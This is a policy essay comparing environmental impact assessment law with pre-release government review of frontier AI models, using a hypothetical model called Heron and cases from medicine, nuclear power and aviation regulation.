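Researchers were borrowing from environmental assessment years before governments began reviewing frontier models. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed that public agencies assess automated decision systems, and that affected communities help decide whether an agency should use them at all. Canada adopted a version for its federal agencies the next year. Officials fill in a questionnaire that gives a system one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. This process is closer to a company's own impact statement than to an independent review, because the agency that wants the system also assesses it.

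*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which first appeared in 2019, draws on California's environmental law to propose a "human impact statement" that would require more than paperwork. A company would have to compare several designs, explain its choice and commit to avoiding discrimination as well as reporting it. Comparing alternatives would be especially useful in a release review. Heron's developer would have to explain why general release was better than 90 days of limited access, an explanation the FRONTIER Act does not require.

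*A relationship and not a thing* (2022) draws a different lesson, that who must answer to whom matters more than what the report contains. People harmed by a US agency's decision can sue over a poor environmental assessment. Such lawsuits helped make assessments cover environmental justice, or whether poor and minority communities bear more than their share of the damage. An AI law that required long reports but let nobody challenge them would leave out this part of the model.

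Many critics accept some form of impact assessment but doubt that the environmental version fits AI. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf et al., 2021) argues that each field works out what counts as an impact, who assesses it and who can demand changes. Environmental law has had decades to settle that the loss of a wetland counts, but there is no similar agreement on whether a review of Heron should cover lost jobs as well as hacked hospitals. A minister who could decide this would have great influence over the result.

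A more serious objection is that assessors depend on the company. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, points out that much of the necessary information and expertise is available only from a system's creators. Companies will therefore have some discretion over the assessment, and regulators will need their willing cooperation. Environmental reviewers have less of this problem, since a rival expert can take water samples from a wetland. The objection is strong against letting developers assess themselves but weaker against a body with its own testers and a right to see records, though its testers would still need the developer's engineers to explain what they were looking at.

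*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) argues that the American rule requiring agencies to respond to public comments is valuable, but warns that harm from opaque, abstract technology is harder to grasp than damage from construction.

Most of these proposals deal with systems that make decisions about people, where harm may appear as a pattern across thousands of cases. Reviewers of frontier models mainly look for rare catastrophes, so they have less data to learn from.

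### A mine cannot move

An approval for the copper mine covers one site that inspectors can visit, while an approval for Heron covers every copy the developer runs and every use that customers find for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists uncertainty about later effects and the many possible ways of releasing a model as special challenges for deployment decisions. A review body must therefore write conditions for uses that nobody has thought of yet, and these conditions work only while the developer hosts the model.

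Environmental offsets have no good equivalent in AI. A mining company may be able to compensate for destroying some habitat by protecting more habitat elsewhere. A developer could reduce the risk of releasing Heron by first paying to repair hospital software. But if an attack still shut down one hospital, better security at another would not make up for it.

A mining company also can't move its ore to a country with weaker rules, whereas an AI developer can choose where to launch. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries, but not in the European Union. In June it postponed the EU launch after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that Google had given it too little information, and Bard became available there in July. The size of the European market gave the regulator influence over Google, but people elsewhere could still use Bard in the meantime.

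That gap matters a great deal for hacking, because criminals can use a model in one country to attack hospitals in another. A refusal should therefore apply to the developer's releases everywhere. The United States could impose this on American companies, but most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. They would do better to join a shared testing program and agree on restrictions with the governments that do have one. A developer could respond by moving its headquarters, though that would take far longer than moving a launch to another country.

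### Less time and weaker science

An average of 1,009 days is much too long for models that developers replace every few months. Environmental approval has the advantage of coming before construction. A release review starts after the developer has trained the model, when every day of waiting costs money.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting earlier, with developers notifying the government before a major training run. As risks grew, developers might also have to submit an argument that the run was acceptably safe, or even obtain approval for it. Reviewers could use the extra months to check security and prepare tests. Before training, nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so a shorter review before release would still be necessary.

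Samuel's plan for Australia suggests another way to save time. He wanted governments to rely less on judging projects one by one and more on national standards and regional plans. For AI, this would mean public rules and continuing review of each developer, followed by a short check of each new model.

Tests of frontier models are immature, but environmental predictions have often been inaccurate too, and governments still find them useful. The more important difference is in what reviewers miss. The British researchers found only six unpredicted impacts across 28 projects, whereas AI testers can fail to notice an ability or a jailbreak. People also deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards, which rarely happens with the safeguards on a mine's waste pond. Reviewers therefore have to be able to add to a model's list of risks after release.

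Specific predictions would work as well for AI as for mines. Heron's developer could predict what share of attack prompts its safeguards would block over the first 90 days. The review body would test this prediction with new attacks as people invented them and publish the result. Over several releases, the public would learn whose predictions to trust.

### A handful of developers and a scattered public

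Australia's federal environmental system handled thousands of referrals, but a frontier review body might see a dozen models a year. Ministers leave almost all environmental decisions to officials, partly because they have no time for hundreds of cases. They could easily take an interest in every frontier model, which makes political interference more tempting. An AI law therefore needs stronger barriers between the minister and individual cases than an environmental law does.

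Small numbers also make bias harder to detect. If the body restricted two of one developer's three models and none of a rival's three, the difference could reflect favoritism or the models' abilities. Outsiders would have to read the body's reasons, since they could learn almost nothing from approval rates. Each decision would also carry more weight as a precedent. If the body accepted a vague condition for Heron, every other developer would ask for the same one, as the Queensland company did with its koala plan.

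The people at risk from a mine usually live near it and can organize, but Heron could endanger a patient in any hospital, and most patients would never hear about the review. Environmental law also gives objectors some power once they organize. In 2018 officials received about 4,300 submissions on a Queensland water pipeline during a ten-day comment period. Their department later could not show that the decision-maker had considered them all, and in 2019 a court set the decision aside.

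An AI review body could have a duty to consider comments when it consults on its tests and thresholds, since a 30-day review leaves no time for public comment. Hospitals, utilities and other likely targets could also choose representatives with a right to be heard during each review.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Residents who distrust the mining company can pay a laboratory to test their wells. They may lack the money, and the company may keep some of its data confidential, but most of the evidence is public. For Heron, the most important evidence could be a working attack on hospital equipment, which nobody should publish.

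The body can still publish its finding and reasons, but only people with security clearances could check all the evidence. If those people all worked for the same minister, their agreement would not reassure many people. At least one other opinion should come from outside the minister's control, for example from a legislature's own testing office or an allied government.

The table sets out the results of the comparison.

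| Difference | What carries over | What needs changing | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can be copied | Conditions on a hosted model | A separate decision on publishing weights | Offsets and site restoration |
| Release cycles last months | Deadlines and rules set in advance | Continuing review of each developer, starting before training | A long separate study for every release |
| Testing is immature | Specific predictions and later monitoring | A list of risks that stays open after release | Treating one assessment as complete |
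| There are only a few developers | Published reasons | Stronger barriers between the minister and individual cases | Judging fairness from approval rates |
| The public is scattered | A duty to consider comments | Consultation on tests, and representatives for likely targets | A general comment period before each release |
| Some evidence is secret | Published findings | A second opinion from cleared experts outside the minister's control | Checks that anyone can repeat |
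| A developer can release elsewhere | Power over access to a large market | Restrictions that apply to releases abroad, and shared testing | Relying on a refusal that applies only at home |

### Medicines, reactors and aircraft

Other industries have approval systems that deal better with some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, notes that Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI supported licensing requirements based on pre-deployment risk assessments. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, also asked for a licensing system. OpenAI's 2026 plan is much weaker. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers the American regulators of medicines, nuclear power and aviation as possible models, but expects a system for regulating AI to be more flexible than any of them. That flexibility would need limits, because officials can also use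 wide discretion to do favors.

Medicines are the best example of staged release. A company normally tests a new drug on dozens of people, then hundreds, then often thousands before the regulator decides whether to approve it, and monitoring continues after approval. That monitoring revealed a rare harm from RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus that is dangerous to infants. American regulators approved it in 1998, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. In July 1999, health officials recommended suspending its use after 15 reports of a serious bowel blockage, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. The vaccine caused the blockage in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, which was too rare for the trials to establish.

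A limited release of Heron could likewise reveal problems that 20 attacks on a test network would miss. But the infants in a vaccine trial resemble those who will receive the vaccine later, while the hospitals and security firms in a limited release do not resemble criminals. Sixty days without incident among these trusted partners would show little about deliberate misuse, so the body would still need teams that try to break the safeguards. It would also need developers to be required to report misuse after general release, when criminals could get access.

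Nuclear regulation offers a way to protect expert advice from the officials who receive it. In 1956 a committee of outside experts told the US Atomic Energy Commission that there was too little information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe at that site. The commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, approved construction anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. In 1957 Congress made the committee permanent by law and required its reports on reactor license applications to be public, except for classified material. The Detroit reactor had a partial meltdown in 1966, which did not harm the public.

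An AI body could have a similar committee, which would publish a short letter on each major review. The letter could not stop Heron's release, but a minister who ignored it would have to do so in public. The committee would be most useful where the decision-maker also wants the industry to grow, as the Commerce Department does. Its duties should be set out in statute. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to cut the reactor committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law required, so how much of that committee's work continues now depends on its statute.

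Aircraft certification shows the danger of relying on the manufacturer. Anthropic modeled its proposal for a power to block releases on the Federal Aviation Administration, which lets employees of aircraft makers perform many checks on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The plane's new software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key officials at the agency did not know about the change. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

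Employees who do the regulator's work still depend on the company for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration to approve such employees individually and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work.

An AI review body could let a developer run routine tests that the body had chosen, as long as it repeated some of them itself. It should not let the developer decide whether a new ability is dangerous, or whether an update to Heron is large enough to need another review. A body with a budget like CAISI's would find it hard to keep those decisions out of the developer's hands, because the developer would have far more engineers and computing power.
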